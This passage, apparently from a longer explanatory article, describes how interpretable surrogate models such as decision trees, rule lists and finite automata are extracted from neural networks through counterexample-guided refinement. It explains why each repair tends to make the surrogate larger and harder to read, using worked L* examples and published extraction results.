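# How surrogate models grow, and become harder to read, as counterexamples are repaired

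## What is a surrogate, and how does a refinement loop work?

A neural network computes its output through a long chain of arithmetic, often with millions of numerical weights. A person can learn very little from the weights about why one input gets a yes and another a no. One response is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that people can read and that copies the network's outputs as closely as possible. Common choices are decision trees, lists of if-then rules, and finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states that read a sequence symbol by symbol. In *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, Mayr and Yovine (2018) used an automaton to give people some insight into why the network classifies a sequence as positive or negative, and to allow further analysis such as formal verification, which checks mathematically whether a system meets a stated requirement.

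A first surrogate rarely matches its network everywhere. Researchers improve it by finding an input on which the two give different outputs, changing the surrogate to give the network's output there, and then looking for the next such input. Each repair brings the surrogate closer to the network, but usually also adds a branch, a rule or a state. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that simplicity is usually used as a proxy for transparency because people find compact models easier to inspect, understand and audit. A surrogate built to be readable may therefore be too large for a person to read by the time it matches the network.

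### Trees, rule lists and automata

Suppose a lender has trained a network that takes an applicant's yearly income and existing debt (both in thousands of dollars) and outputs either "approve" or "refuse". A decision tree that imitates it might begin with the test "income at most 30". Applicants who meet that test reach a leaf with the output "refuse". The others go on to a second test, "debt at most 40", which leads to "approve" if they meet it and "refuse" if they don't. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) describe their trees this way in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. Every internal node has one test of the form "feature i is at most t", every leaf has one output, and the tests on the path from the top of the tree to a leaf define the region of inputs that the leaf covers.

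This tree has three leaves and five nodes. A tree with two-way splits and k leaves always has 2k − 1 nodes, so it can look nearly twice as large when measured in nodes rather than leaves, and a single paper may use both measures. Bastani and colleagues plot their results against the total number of nodes, but their description of the algorithm uses "of size k" for a tree with k − 1 splits, which has k leaves. One of their 31-node trees would therefore have 16 leaves.

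A rule list for the same network could read: if income is at most 30, refuse; otherwise, if debt is above 40, refuse; otherwise approve. The rules are checked in order, so the second applies only when the first does not. The size of a rule list is either the number of rules or the number of conditions in them. Both are two here, not counting the final "otherwise". But a rule can join several conditions with "and", so a list of ten rules may contain ten conditions or sixty.

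Automata suit networks that read sequences. Suppose a second network reads a borrower's payment history as a string of letters, p for a month with a payment and m for a missed month, and accepts or rejects the borrower. An automaton that imitates it might have three states: no miss last month, one miss, and two misses in a row. From either of the first two states, p leads to the first state and m leads to the next one. The automaton never leaves the third state. It accepts if the history ends in the first or second state, so it accepts pmpm and rejects pmmp. An automaton's size is its number of states, here three.

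### Fidelity is agreement with the network

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same output. It can be measured by running both models on a test set and counting the matches. It does not depend on the true answer, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan.

A surrogate's fidelity can differ widely from its accuracy. Suppose a network is right about 80 of 100 past applicants whose repayment record is known. A surrogate that matches the network on 95 of them has a fidelity of 95%. Because there are only two possible outputs, exactly one of the two models is right on each of the five mismatches, so the surrogate's accuracy can be anywhere from 75% to 85%. Another surrogate that is right about all 100 applicants has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of 80%. It would make a better lending rule than the network, but it is a poor surrogate because it reproduces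 none of the network's 20 errors, which an auditor would most want to find.

Published figures show the same gap. On a prostate cancer dataset of 97 cases, Bastani and colleagues' neural network scored 0.723 against the true labels, while the tree they extracted from it scored 0.842 against the network's outputs. Both figures are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed positives and false alarms. Bastani and colleagues use F1 for two-class problems and the share of matches for problems with more classes, so their two-class figures are closely related to fidelity as defined here but are not the same measure. Their model for diabetes risk, a random forest (a model that pools the votes of many trees), scored only 0.24 on the task. A tree that copied that forest exactly would be a perfect surrogate and would predict diabetes just as badly.

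Fidelity also depends on which inputs one tests. In *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021) define a learned model's error as the probability that it and its target differ on an input drawn from a fixed distribution D. Fidelity is one minus that error, so it is defined only for a given D.

The same tree can have different fidelity to the same network depending on which applicants are used to measure it. Suppose the loan network outputs "approve" for incomes above 30 with debt of at most 40 and, through some accident of training, also for lower incomes with debt of at most 5. The three-leaf tree reproduces the first rule but misses the second. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and debts evenly from 0 to 50, the second rule covers 30% × 10% = 3% of applicants, so fidelity is 97%. If another lender's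 applicants have the same spread of debts but 90% of them earn 30 or less, the second rule covers 9% of them and fidelity is 91%.

A surrogate with high fidelity can still have counterexamples, which are inputs on which it and the network disagree. There are 4,096 possible payment histories of twelve months. If every history is equally likely and the automaton disagrees with the network on four of them, its fidelity is 99.9%. One can check all 4,096 histories, but five years of payments give about 10^18, which is too many to check.

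A surrogate may have counterexamples among inputs that no one tests. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) examines an earlier method, VPL*, which extracts grammars for nested sequences such as balanced brackets. Its learner records every unbalanced sequence as rejected without running the network on it. If the network accepts some of those sequences, the surrogate is wrong about them, and a test on balanced sequences alone would not find the errors.

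### Build, search, repair, repeat

The vocabulary for the refinement loop comes from the theory of learning by asking questions. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes several kinds of question a learner can ask. In a membership query, the learner submits one input and gets back its label. In an equivalence query, it submits a whole hypothesis and gets back either a yes or a counterexample. Angluin's earlier algorithm, L* (1987), learns a finite automaton from these two kinds of query. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses a trained recurrent network to answer the queries. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal vector of numbers as it goes.

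The loop starts when the algorithm builds a surrogate from inputs that the network has labelled. Anyone who can run the network can label any input, including inputs that appear in no dataset. Each request for a label, called a membership query, takes only one run of the network.

The next step, searching for a counterexample, amounts to an equivalence query and is the hard part. Weiss and colleagues consider an exact answer for a recurrent network probably intractable. The simplest substitute is to draw inputs at random and compare outputs, but this takes longer the closer the surrogate already is to the network. Weiss and colleagues instead divide the space of the network's internal vectors into a few regions and treat each region as a state, which gives a second, rougher automaton. When the two automata disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong about the network, and running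 the network on that input shows which. If the surrogate is wrong, the input is a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, the algorithm divides its regions more finely and compares again. Every counterexample found this way is real, because the network itself has labelled it.

Then the algorithm repairs the surrogate. In a tree it can replace a leaf with a new test and two new leaves, and in a rule list it can insert a rule. L* adds the counterexample to its table of labelled sequences and proposes a new automaton, typically with more states. A single counterexample seldom determines the repair. If an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 45 gets "refuse", the algorithm still needs more runs of the network to find the level of debt at which refusals begin. Bastani and colleagues build this extra sampling into the growth of the tree instead of waiting for individual counterexamples.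 They fit a probability distribution to the training data, draw fresh inputs from it that land in a given leaf (1,000 for the diabetes forest), label them with the model under study, and split whichever leaf gains most from splitting.

After the repair the search begins again. For the loan network, with evenly spread incomes and debts and with each repair placing its threshold exactly right, the loop could run like this:

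| Tree | Leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if income is above 30, otherwise refuse | 2 | 83% |
| Add a test for higher incomes: refuse if debt is above 40 | 3 | 97% |
| Add a test for lower incomes: approve if debt is at most 5 | 4 | 100% |

Each repair adds one leaf. The first raises fidelity by 14 points and the second by 3, because the second affects fewer applicants. Real networks seldom follow two or three clean thresholds, so a loop on one has no such obvious stopping point.

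### When the search finds nothing

Failing to find a counterexample, whether by random or clever search, does not prove that the surrogate and the network are equivalent. Weiss and colleagues point out that even when their two automata agree completely, the network may still differ from both. Da Silva and Yovine explain a similar limit of the detector they added to VPL*, which runs the network on the unbalanced sequences that the original learner skipped. If the network accepts even one of these sequences, no grammar of the assumed kind can match it. Finding none proves much less, partly because the learner's own path determines which sequences the detector tries. The results therefore can't even be used to estimate how often the network accepts unbalanced sequences.

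Random testing with a fixed distribution does yield such an estimate, and Angluin worked out how many tests it needs. Choose a tolerated error ε and a tolerated risk δ. In round i of the loop, counting from 0, accept the surrogate only if it agrees with the network on at least

q_i = (1/ε) (ln(1/δ) + (i + 1) ln 2)

independent random inputs. Mayr and colleagues credit the rule to the 1987 paper on L*. They count rounds from 1 and so write i where the formula here has i + 1. Angluin gave the argument again in 1988, and it is short. Suppose the surrogate's error is at least ε. Then each random input has a chance of at most 1 − ε of missing every disagreement, and q inputs in a row miss them all with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^q, which is less than e^(−εq). Putting q_i into that expression gives δ/2^(i+1), which is δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second, δ/8 in the third. However many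 rounds there are, these risks add up to no more than δ. The test has to grow from round to round because each new surrogate is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first round (i = 0) needs 100 × (2.996 + 0.693) inputs, which rounds up to 369. The tenth round (i = 9) needs 993. Each further round needs about 69 more inputs, and reducing ε to 0.001 multiplies every figure by about ten. With 95% confidence, a surrogate that passes has a fidelity of at least 99% on the distribution that supplied the test inputs. This guarantee doesn't cover other distributions, and counterexamples may still exist on this one. The automaton that differs from its network on four payment histories out of 4,096 would pass the 369-input test about 70% of the time, which is the correct result because its error is well under 1%.

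The approximate goal can be much easier to meet than the exact one. In a deliberately awkward example of Angluin's, the target is a single unknown string of n binary digits. A learner that has only equivalence queries may need 2^n − 1 of them to identify the string exactly, which is over a million for n = 20. The approximate goal takes a number of random examples that grows only in proportion to n. The learner may then return the wrong string and still meet the standard, because this happens only when neither string is likely to turn up in the sampling.

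The loop may also never produce an accepted automaton. L* is sure to finish if some finite automaton matches the network exactly, but for some recurrent networks none does, so every round can produce a new counterexample. Weiss and colleagues set a limit on time or size and keep the last automaton that L* proposed. Mayr and colleagues cap the number of states and derive an error bound for an automaton that reached the cap while disagreeing with the network on k of the inputs in its last test. This bound rises quickly with k. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it is 2.6% for one disagreement and 7.8% for five, compared with 1% for none.

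## Why does repairing a disagreement make a surrogate larger?

A surrogate is small because it treats many inputs alike. A decision tree gives the same output to every input in a leaf, and an automaton keeps no record of a sequence except the state it has reached. A counterexample is an input that the surrogate groups with others although the network treats it differently. A repair usually has to split the group to correct that output without changing the ones that were already right, and the split adds a state, a leaf or a rule. With L*, one can work out exactly when a split is unavoidable.

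### How L* builds an automaton

L* learns the network's language, which is the set of words the network accepts, and stores the network's outputs in an observation table. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) defines the table by two sets of words, S for the rows and E for the columns. The entry in row s and column e is the network's output on s followed by e, with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", so each entry takes one membership query. Below the rows for S, the table has a row for every word formed by adding one symbol to the end of a word in S. S must contain every prefix (beginning) of its words, and E every suffix (ending) of its words. Both sets start with only the empty word.

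L* puts two words in the same state if they have the same row, which means the network has given the same output after both of them for every continuation in E. The table has to meet two conditions before L* proposes an automaton.

The table is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. If a row doesn't, reading one more symbol from an existing state leads to a state the table doesn't have yet, and L* moves that row's word into S.

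The table is consistent if any two words in S with the same row still have the same row after the same symbol is added to both. If two such words don't, the extended words differ in some column e for some symbol a. L* then adds a column for a followed by e, which gives the two original words different rows.

A closed and consistent table defines a hypothesis automaton with one state for each distinct row in the upper part. The automaton starts in the row of the empty word, and the symbol a leads from the row of s to the row of s followed by a. A state accepts if its entry in the empty-word column is 1. If the search finds a counterexample, L* adds it and all its prefixes to S, fills in the new entries, makes the table closed and consistent again, and proposes another automaton.

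### Three 0s in a row

Suppose a network reads words of 0s and 1s and accepts those that do not contain 000. The first table has the rows "empty", "0" and "1" and a single column. The network accepts all three words, so the rows are identical and the first hypothesis has one state, which accepts every word.

The shortest counterexample is 000. L* adds 0, 00 and 000 to S. With one column, 0 and 00 both have the entry 1, but one more 0 turns them into 00, which the network accepts, and 000, which it rejects. L* therefore adds the column 0. Now the empty word and 0 still have the same row, but 0 and 00 no longer do, so L* adds the column 00. The table is then closed and consistent:

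| Word | followed by nothing | followed by 0 | followed by 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *1, 01 and 001* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *0000 and 0001* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four words in the upper part have four different rows, so the new hypothesis has four states. It enters the fourth state once it has read three 0s in a row and stays there. Until then, its state depends on whether the word so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s. This hypothesis matches the network exactly. The table has nine rows and three columns, but its 27 entries correspond to only 19 different words, so filling it takes 19 runs of the network.

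The number of states that one counterexample adds depends on the language. Here the counterexample 000 adds three states. In an example from *Learning a DFA* (Vempala and Niu, 2019), the target accepts words in which the number of 0s is a multiple of three, and 000 adds one state, taking the hypothesis from two states to three.

### One exceptional word

Now suppose the network follows the same rule but, through some accident of training, also accepts one extra word, 0001. To find the smallest automaton that matches it, we can ask which continuations the network would accept after each prefix. Two prefixes can share a state only if the network accepts the same continuations after both, because otherwise one state would need two different outputs for some continuation. *Optimizing Automata Learning via Monads* (2017) points out that an observation table with every possible word in its rows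 and columns would group words in this way.

| Read so far | What the network still accepts |
|---|---|
| nothing | words without 000, and 0001 |
| 0 | words without 000 that don't start with 00, and 001 |
| 00 | words without 000 that don't start with 0, and 01 |
| 000 | only 1 |
| 0001 | only the empty word |
| 1 | words without 000 |
| 10 | words without 000 that don't start with 00 |
| 100 | words without 000 that don't start with 0 |
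| 0000 | nothing |

Every other word leads to one of the last four rows. All nine rows differ, so the smallest automaton has nine states. The last four are the states of the old automaton. The first five exist only because the automaton has to track whether the input so far could still turn out to be 0001.

By the same argument, repairing one exceptional word of length n adds at most n + 1 states. The word has n + 1 prefixes, counting the empty word and the word itself, and each may need its own state, while all other words can keep their old states. This fits the experience of Weiss and colleagues, who found that long counterexamples often made the automaton much larger without helping it generalize. They therefore always give L* the shortest counterexample available.

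The five extra states add very little fidelity. Of the 2,047 binary words of length 10 or less, the four-state automaton for "no three 0s in a row" agrees with the network on 2,046, or 99.95%, and the nine-state automaton agrees on all of them.

L* would not even propose that four-state automaton to a network with this exception. When it adds 000 to S, it also has to fill in the row for 0001, which the network accepts. With the columns "nothing", "0" and "00", this row is 1 0 0, the same as the row for 00. The next hypothesis therefore treats 0001 like 00 and goes on to accept words such as 00011, which the network rejects. If the search always returns the shortest counterexample, and the first in numerical order when several are equally short, the whole run looks like this:

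| Counterexample just repaired | States | Agreement on the 2,047 words |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 1 | 53.9% |
| 000 | 4 | 72.8% |
| 00001 | 6 | 97.5% |
| 10001 | 9 | 100% |

Each hypothesis must match every entry in the table, including the one for 0001, so L* can't ignore the exception and keep the simple rule. Stopping this run at six states would give a surrogate that is both larger and less faithful than the four-state automaton.

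### Why each counterexample adds a state, and where the growth ends

L* guarantees that every counterexample adds at least one state and that no hypothesis has more states than the smallest automaton for the network's language. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* gives short proofs of both. The proofs use a version of L* that keeps one access word for each state (a word that leads to that state) and a set of test words that distinguish the access words.

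The upper limit follows from the test words. For any two access words, some test word, appended to both, makes the network accept one and reject the other. An automaton that led both access words to the same state would give the same output for both extended words, so one output would be wrong. Any automaton that matches the network exactly therefore needs at least as many states as there are access words.

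The six-state automaton above illustrates why a counterexample always adds a state. It accepts the counterexample 10001, which the network rejects. After reading the first 1, the automaton is back in its starting state, whose access word is the empty word, so it treats 1 like the empty word. If that were correct, the network would give the same output on 10001 as on 0001. But the network accepts 0001, so 1 needs its own state, with 0001 as the test word that distinguishes it from the empty word.

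Every counterexample contains the same kind of conflict. Suppose the learner replaces longer and longer beginnings of the word with the access word of the state that the automaton has reached at that point. Before any replacement, the network gives its original output. Once the whole word is replaced, only the last state's access word remains. The network agrees with the automaton on that word, so it gives the opposite of its original output. The output must therefore flip at some step in between, where the automaton has merged two words that the network treats differently. The learner can find this step by binary search, with a number of queries that grows only logarithmically with the word's length.

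Together, the guarantees limit the number of repairs. If the smallest exact automaton has m states, L* starts with at least one state and needs at most m − 1 counterexamples. For the network with the exception, this limit is eight, and the run above needed three.

A repair can add a state without improving fidelity. In one of the Oxford examples, the target accepts words whose number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The first hypothesis has one state and rejects everything, and the counterexample is bbb. The repaired automaton has two states but still rejects everything, so bbb is a counterexample again. The next repair gives the automaton four states, and it then matches the target. In the version that adds all the counterexample's prefixes to the table, the next hypothesis always classifies the counterexample correctly, because the table now contains it.

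The upper limit also depends on the network, not the task it was trained on. Someone who trained a network to reject words with three 0s in a row might expect a limit of four states, but if the network also accepts the word 0001, the limit is nine.

If no finite automaton matches the network, the surrogate can grow without limit. The standard example is balanced brackets, where a word with k open brackets needs exactly k closing ones, so each value of k needs its own state. An automaton that handles nesting up to depth d needs d + 2 states, one for each number of open brackets from 0 to d and one for words that have already failed. When Weiss and colleagues ran L* on networks trained on balanced brackets, every automaton it proposed was right up to some depth, and every counterexample raised that depth by one. On a network that had learned bracket matching at every depth, this process would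 never end.

### Boxing off a region in a tree or rule list

A tree's inputs are often numbers, in which case an exception is a small region instead of a single word. The three-leaf loan tree approves applicants with an income above 30 and a debt of at most 40. If the network refuses a small group of these applicants, with incomes between 60 and 62 and debts between 10 and 12, the tree needs four new tests to isolate the group, one for each edge of the region: income at most 62, income at most 60, debt at most 12 and debt at most 10.

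Each of the four tests adds one leaf, so the tree grows from three leaves to seven, or from five nodes to 13. If incomes and debts are spread evenly over the same ranges as before, the group is 2% × 4% = 0.08% of applicants. The four extra leaves therefore raise fidelity by 0.08 percentage points, whereas in the earlier refinement loop on the loan network, one extra leaf raised it by 14 points and another by 3.

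Isolating a box inside a leaf takes up to two tests per feature, one for the lower limit and one for the upper. With 20 features, isolating one region could add 40 leaves. Fewer tests are enough if the region reaches the edge of the leaf or if some features don't matter. The rule for lower incomes with a debt of at most 5 took only one test, because nothing else limited the region within its leaf.

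A rule list needs only one new rule for the same repair: "if income is above 60 and at most 62, and debt is above 10 and at most 12, refuse". The rule has to come before the final "otherwise approve" to have any effect. The list grows from two rules to three, but from two conditions to six, so how much the repair seems to add depends on whether one counts rules or conditions.

The list still has an advantage over the tree, because no rule in the repaired list has more than four conditions, while an applicant in the refused group goes through six tests in the repaired tree. *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) showed that lists whose rules have at most k conditions can represent everything that trees of depth k can, and more.

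### Refitting instead of patching

These repairs keep the old tree and add to it. Another method keeps all the counterexamples found so far and builds a new tree from scratch whenever one is added. Suppose the loan network approves an applicant with a high income and a debt of 42, but the tree rejects the applicant because its debt threshold is 40. A patch adds a leaf for this applicant. Refitting the tree can instead move the threshold to 43, if no earlier example rules this out.

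Avellaneda (2019), in *Learning Optimal Decision Trees from Large Datasets*, built a loop of this kind that checks trees against a dataset instead of a network. The loop starts with no examples. A SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true, searches for a tree of a given depth that correctly classifies every example collected so far. The loop then adds an example from the dataset that this tree gets wrong and calls the solver again. It increases the depth only when the solver has shown that no tree of the current depth fits the collected examples. More examples can only rule trees out, so the required depth never falls, but it can stay the same for many rounds.

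In a worked example with four yes/no features, five counterexamples in a row change the tree, but it keeps three tests and four leaves throughout. On Mouse, a dataset of 1,728 examples, the loop needed 33 of the examples on average to find a tree that classified all 1,728 correctly. The loop started at depth 1 and this tree had depth 4, so the depth increased only three times.

A tree of minimum depth can still have more nodes than necessary. On the Mouse dataset, minimizing only the depth produced a tree with 31 nodes, and then also minimizing the number of nodes produced one with 15. On Car, a larger dataset, the second method needed 136 nodes at depth 8, while an earlier method that did not limit the depth had found a deeper tree with 92.

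Finding the smallest tree also takes a lot of computation. Avellaneda could run the method on only 6 of 16 datasets from an earlier comparison, because some datasets needed trees too large and deep to find.

Most tree algorithms save time by choosing tests one at a time, starting at the top, without guaranteeing the smallest tree. Fürnkranz's *Integrative Windowing* explains that every example affects the choice of the first test, so adding a few counterexamples can change the tree from the top down, and nothing ensures that its size stays the same. An algorithm that learns rules one at a time is more stable because it judges each rule only by the examples that the rule covers, and a rule that is already correct produces no new counterexamples.

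### Three causes of growth

A surrogate may grow because the network has structure the surrogate hasn't captured yet, because the network's behavior has exceptions, or because the surrogate's form suits the network badly. In all three cases, the loop finds a counterexample and adds a part to the surrogate, so you can't tell the cause from growth alone.

Some growth reflects real structure in the target, as in a chess problem that Fürnkranz uses. The task is to recognize which of 262,144 positions with a king and rook against a king are illegal. Seven rules describe the illegal positions completely. The broadest covers 11.5% of all positions, and the two narrowest cover 1,456 positions each, or 0.56%. A small random sample is usually enough to learn the broad rules but contains few examples of the narrow ones, so a repair loop tends to find the narrow ones later, through counterexamples, and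 the surrogate stops growing once it has all seven.

Low coverage therefore doesn't make something an exception. A better sign is how many other inputs a repair corrects along with the counterexample. One short rule settles 1,456 positions in the chess problem, while the repair for 0001 took five states and settled one word.

Networks have exceptions of this kind. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognize simple email addresses, and it made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Their search soon found that it accepted 25.net and 5x.nem, neither of which contains an @, although it correctly rejected 0ch.nom and 9s.not. An automaton that copies this network has to reproduce these errors, which follow no obvious rule.

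A refinement loop is especially prone to collecting exceptions because it uses only disagreements, and once the surrogate has the general rule right, the only disagreements left are exceptions. Fürnkranz describes the same effect with wrongly labelled data. A correct set of rules disagrees with the wrong labels, so the loop adds just these examples to its training set. When 5% of the labels in the chess problem were replaced at random, the strictest version of the loop became unacceptably slow because it added every example. A surrogate, though, has to reproduce exceptions rather than ignore them as noise, since fidelity means copying what the network does.

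The third cause is a poor match between the network and the form of the surrogate. A grammar can describe balanced brackets in a few lines, but an automaton needs a new state for every level of nesting. The number of chess rules also depends on what a condition can express. Seven rules are enough if a condition can express that one piece stands between two others. If conditions can only compare two coordinates, each of the two narrowest rules becomes two, and the same problem takes nine rules.

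The difference in size between two kinds of surrogate can be much larger. Suppose a network accepts a word of ten binary digits only if it has an odd number of 1s. An automaton needs two states for this, "odd so far" and "even so far". A decision tree that tests one digit at a time needs 1,024 leaves, because any digit it hasn't tested could still change the answer.

For other functions, the automaton is the larger representation. A single artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and compares the sum with a threshold. The University of Oxford notes include an exercise to show that, for n binary inputs and whole-number weights, an automaton can copy such a unit with a number of states roughly proportional to n × W, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. If the network accepts only when k such units all do, the bound becomes (n ×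 W)^k. Trees also grow large when a boundary is slanted, such as a debt limit that rises with income, because they have to approximate it with many small steps.

Weiss and colleagues argue that all the complexity in an automaton extracted with their method comes from the network, because a concrete input to the network justifies each state. This is true if complexity is measured in states, but the network's behaviour need not be complicated in any other sense, as the bracket example shows.

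The causes can also overlap. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on words of 32 symbols to recognize those with an odd number of 1s. On words of 100 symbols, the transformers gave correct outputs for only about the first 17 symbols on average. When a transformer fails on longer words like this, their extraction method runs until its time limit and returns a large automaton.

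In a simplified case, a network is right about every word of up to 32 symbols and rejects all longer ones. The smallest automaton that matches it has 65 states instead of two, because it has to count the symbols as well as keep track of odd and even. The network really does depend on length, though nobody intended it to. But the growth is also partly due to the surrogate's form, since a rule list that could use word length as a feature would need only one extra rule, "if the word has more than 32 symbols, reject".

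Trying a second form of surrogate on the same network can help tell the causes apart. If the size drops sharply, as it does for the ten-digit example when an automaton replaces a tree, the first form was a bad match. Isolated exceptions are likely to add a lot to the size of any form, because each one needs its own description.

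## How large do automata extracted from networks become, and what does the size buy?

It is easier to judge whether an extracted automaton is too large if we know how many states the network's task needs. Weiss and colleagues generated small automata at random, trained a recurrent network on the language of each one, and ran L* on each network. If the extraction returns the original automaton, the surrogate has the right size and the search has found no difference between the network's language and its task. If it returns a larger one, the network does something its task doesn't require, or L* has not finished copying it.

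### Networks trained on known automata

The experiment used 54 random automata. A third had five states and a three-letter alphabet, a third had five states and a five-letter alphabet, and a third had ten states and a three-letter alphabet. Half of the recurrent networks were LSTMs and half were GRUs, with 50, 100 or 500 hidden units per layer. Every network correctly classified all its training words and at least 99.9% of a fresh random sample of words of up to 28 symbols, so the target automaton itself would have had a fidelity of at least 99.9% on such words.

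The rougher automaton used to search for counterexamples starts with a single region containing all the network's internal (hidden) vectors. Weiss and colleagues warn that with one region, it may agree with a tiny, wrong hypothesis and end the search. They therefore make the first split along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most, which gives up to 2^10 = 1,024 regions. Each later split adds only one region. The time limit for each extraction was 30 seconds.

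In 36 of the 54 cases, the result was the target automaton. Of the other 18 automata, seven had one state too many and two had too few. The remaining nine had between 11 and 145 too many, and all nine of those extractions ran out of time. They come from five groups of three networks:

| Network | Letters | Target states | Extracted states | Fidelity at length 10 | Fidelity at length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
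| LSTM, 50 units | 5 | 5 | 68, 59, 115 | 99.96% | 99.93% |
| LSTM, 100 units | 5 | 5 | 57, 5, 38 | 99.96% | 99.90% |
| GRU, 50 units | 5 | 5 | 150, 93, 5 | 100% | 99.86% |
| GRU, 100 units | 5 | 5 | 5, 5, 16 | 100% | 99.96% |
| GRU, 50 units | 3 | 10 | 11, 11, 155 | 99.96% | 99.93% |

Each fidelity is an average over three networks, with 1,000 random words per network, so 99.93% means two mismatches in 3,000 words. Up to length 28, the target automata already agreed with their networks on at least 99.9% of random words, so the extra states could raise agreement by at most 0.1 percentage points. The extra states might matter more on longer words if the networks disagree with their targets more often there, but Weiss and colleagues give no figures for the target automata at those lengths.

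Having too few states lowered fidelity much more than having too many. One extraction accepted a two-state automaton for a five-state language, and another ran out of time with nine states instead of ten. Average fidelity at length 10 was 92.96% in the two-state automaton's group and 92.30% in the nine-state one's. If the other two automata in each group matched their networks almost perfectly, as automata did nearly everywhere else, the two-state automaton agreed with its network on about 79% of words and the nine-state one on about 77%. Plotted against size, fidelity would rise steeply until the automaton reached the target's size, then stay almost flat for the next hundred states.

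The single extra states may come from networks giving the wrong output on the empty word. An exact automaton needs at most one more state to reproduce that error. Four of the seven came from GRU networks trained on ten-state languages, and the training data for these networks never included the empty word. Weiss and colleagues don't say whether this is what happened.

Eight of the nine badly overgrown automata came from five-letter languages. There are nearly 10 million words of ten symbols over five letters, against 59,049 over three, so training probably left many more words on which the networks could behave oddly. None of the nine came from a network with 500 units. These larger networks may have learned simpler rules, but they also take longer to run, so L* may just have made fewer repairs in 30 seconds. Weiss and colleagues report that, for some networks, running the loop until the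 two automata agree can take a long time and produce more than 30,000 states.

### The counting network

For one network, Weiss and colleagues published every counterexample found after the loop had reached the right automaton. The task was to accept words in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, each at least once, with lowercase letters allowed anywhere. A digit may repeat before the next one appears, so a1b12c345 is valid, but 512345 is not because the first 5 comes too early. An automaton needs seven states: one before the first digit, one for each digit reached, and one for words that have already failed. An LSTM trained on 20,000 words classified all of them and another 2,000 test words correctly.

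L* proposed this seven-state automaton after 9.5 seconds and two counterexamples. Since the network had made no mistakes on the 22,000 words, the automaton agreed with it on all of them. After another 85 seconds, the search found the counterexample aca11, which the network accepts although it contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. Twelve more counterexamples followed, and when the 400 seconds were up, the automaton had 118 states. It matched the network on the whole training set and on more than 99.9% of the sampled words at every length.

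All 13 of the later counterexamples consist of two to four letters followed by 11. The network wrongly accepts five of them, including blw11 and pgl11. It correctly rejects the other eight, such as hu11 and dnm11, and so did the seven-state automaton. Earlier repairs had made the surrogate wrong about these eight, so more than half of the repairs after the first 9.5 seconds corrected errors that the loop had introduced. The same thing happened on a small scale with the network that accepts 0001, where fitting that one word led L* to accept 00011 as well.

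The fidelity figures could hardly have shown a benefit from the 111 added states. Only about one in 1,600 five-symbol words over this alphabet consists of three letters followed by 11, and the network accepts only some of those. Random words are also a weak test for this language as a whole. Only about four in a million random ten-symbol words belong to it, so a one-state automaton that rejects everything would agree with a well-trained network on more than 99.9% of such words. The training set is a better test because half of its words are valid, but the seven-state automaton already had 100% fidelity there.

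The search usefully showed that the network accepts aca11. One could report this by listing the five wrongly accepted words next to the seven-state automaton. The 118-state automaton also classifies every other word of this kind, but probably badly. After each repair, the search took only between half a second and six seconds to find another short word ending in 11 that the new automaton got wrong.

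L* never builds an automaton larger than the smallest exact one, so any automaton that matches this network exactly has at least 118 states. This size confirms aca11's finding that the network has not learned the seven-state rule, and it shows that the network's departures from the rule are numerous or irregular. The 118 states and their 3,658 transitions (31 per state) don't give a reader a usable description of those departures.

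### More states and less fidelity

A GRU trained on simple lists in JSON, a common text format for data, led to an even larger automaton, although six states are enough to recognize these lists. A valid word is a pair of brackets that is either empty or contains items separated by commas, with each of the five kinds of item written as a single symbol. This network also made no mistakes on 20,000 training and 2,000 test words.

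After 3.8 seconds, L* proposed an automaton that was almost right but allowed a comma before the closing bracket. The next counterexample was "[[,]", which the network wrongly accepts. Once that word was in the table, L* could no longer propose the intended automaton. After 400 seconds the automaton had 441 states and agreed with the network on the training set and on all the sampled words. The intended six-state automaton would also have agreed with the network on the whole training set. Eight of the 12 counterexamples after the first almost-right automaton were words that the network wrongly accepts, including lists that never close, so this network's errors seem more varied than those of the counting network.

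For the network trained on email addresses, the automaton grew without becoming faithful to the network. L* proposed an automaton with 134 states after 178 seconds. The search found a counterexample within five seconds, and L* was still working on the next automaton when time ran out at 400 seconds. On the training set, half of which was valid addresses, the 134-state automaton agreed with the network at a rate close to chance. The network classified every word in that set correctly, although it accepts invalid strings such as 25.net elsewhere, so an automaton written by hand from the definition of a valid address would have matched it completely on the training set.

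An automaton with 134 states can do so badly because L* only has to fit the words in its table. All the counterexamples listed for this network have six or seven symbols, while the training words have up to 34. An automaton that merges states based on short, odd examples can be wrong about most ordinary addresses. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton can represent this network's behavior.

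The choice of learning algorithm affects how closely fidelity can be tracked as an automaton grows. According to Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), L* reaches its final automaton in relatively few rounds, while another algorithm, KV, needs n rounds to learn an automaton with n states. KV's slower growth lets them stop learning early when a network's behavior doesn't fit any finite automaton. It would also allow a fidelity measurement after each new state, whereas L* can add several states between hypotheses.

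### Growth that follows a pattern

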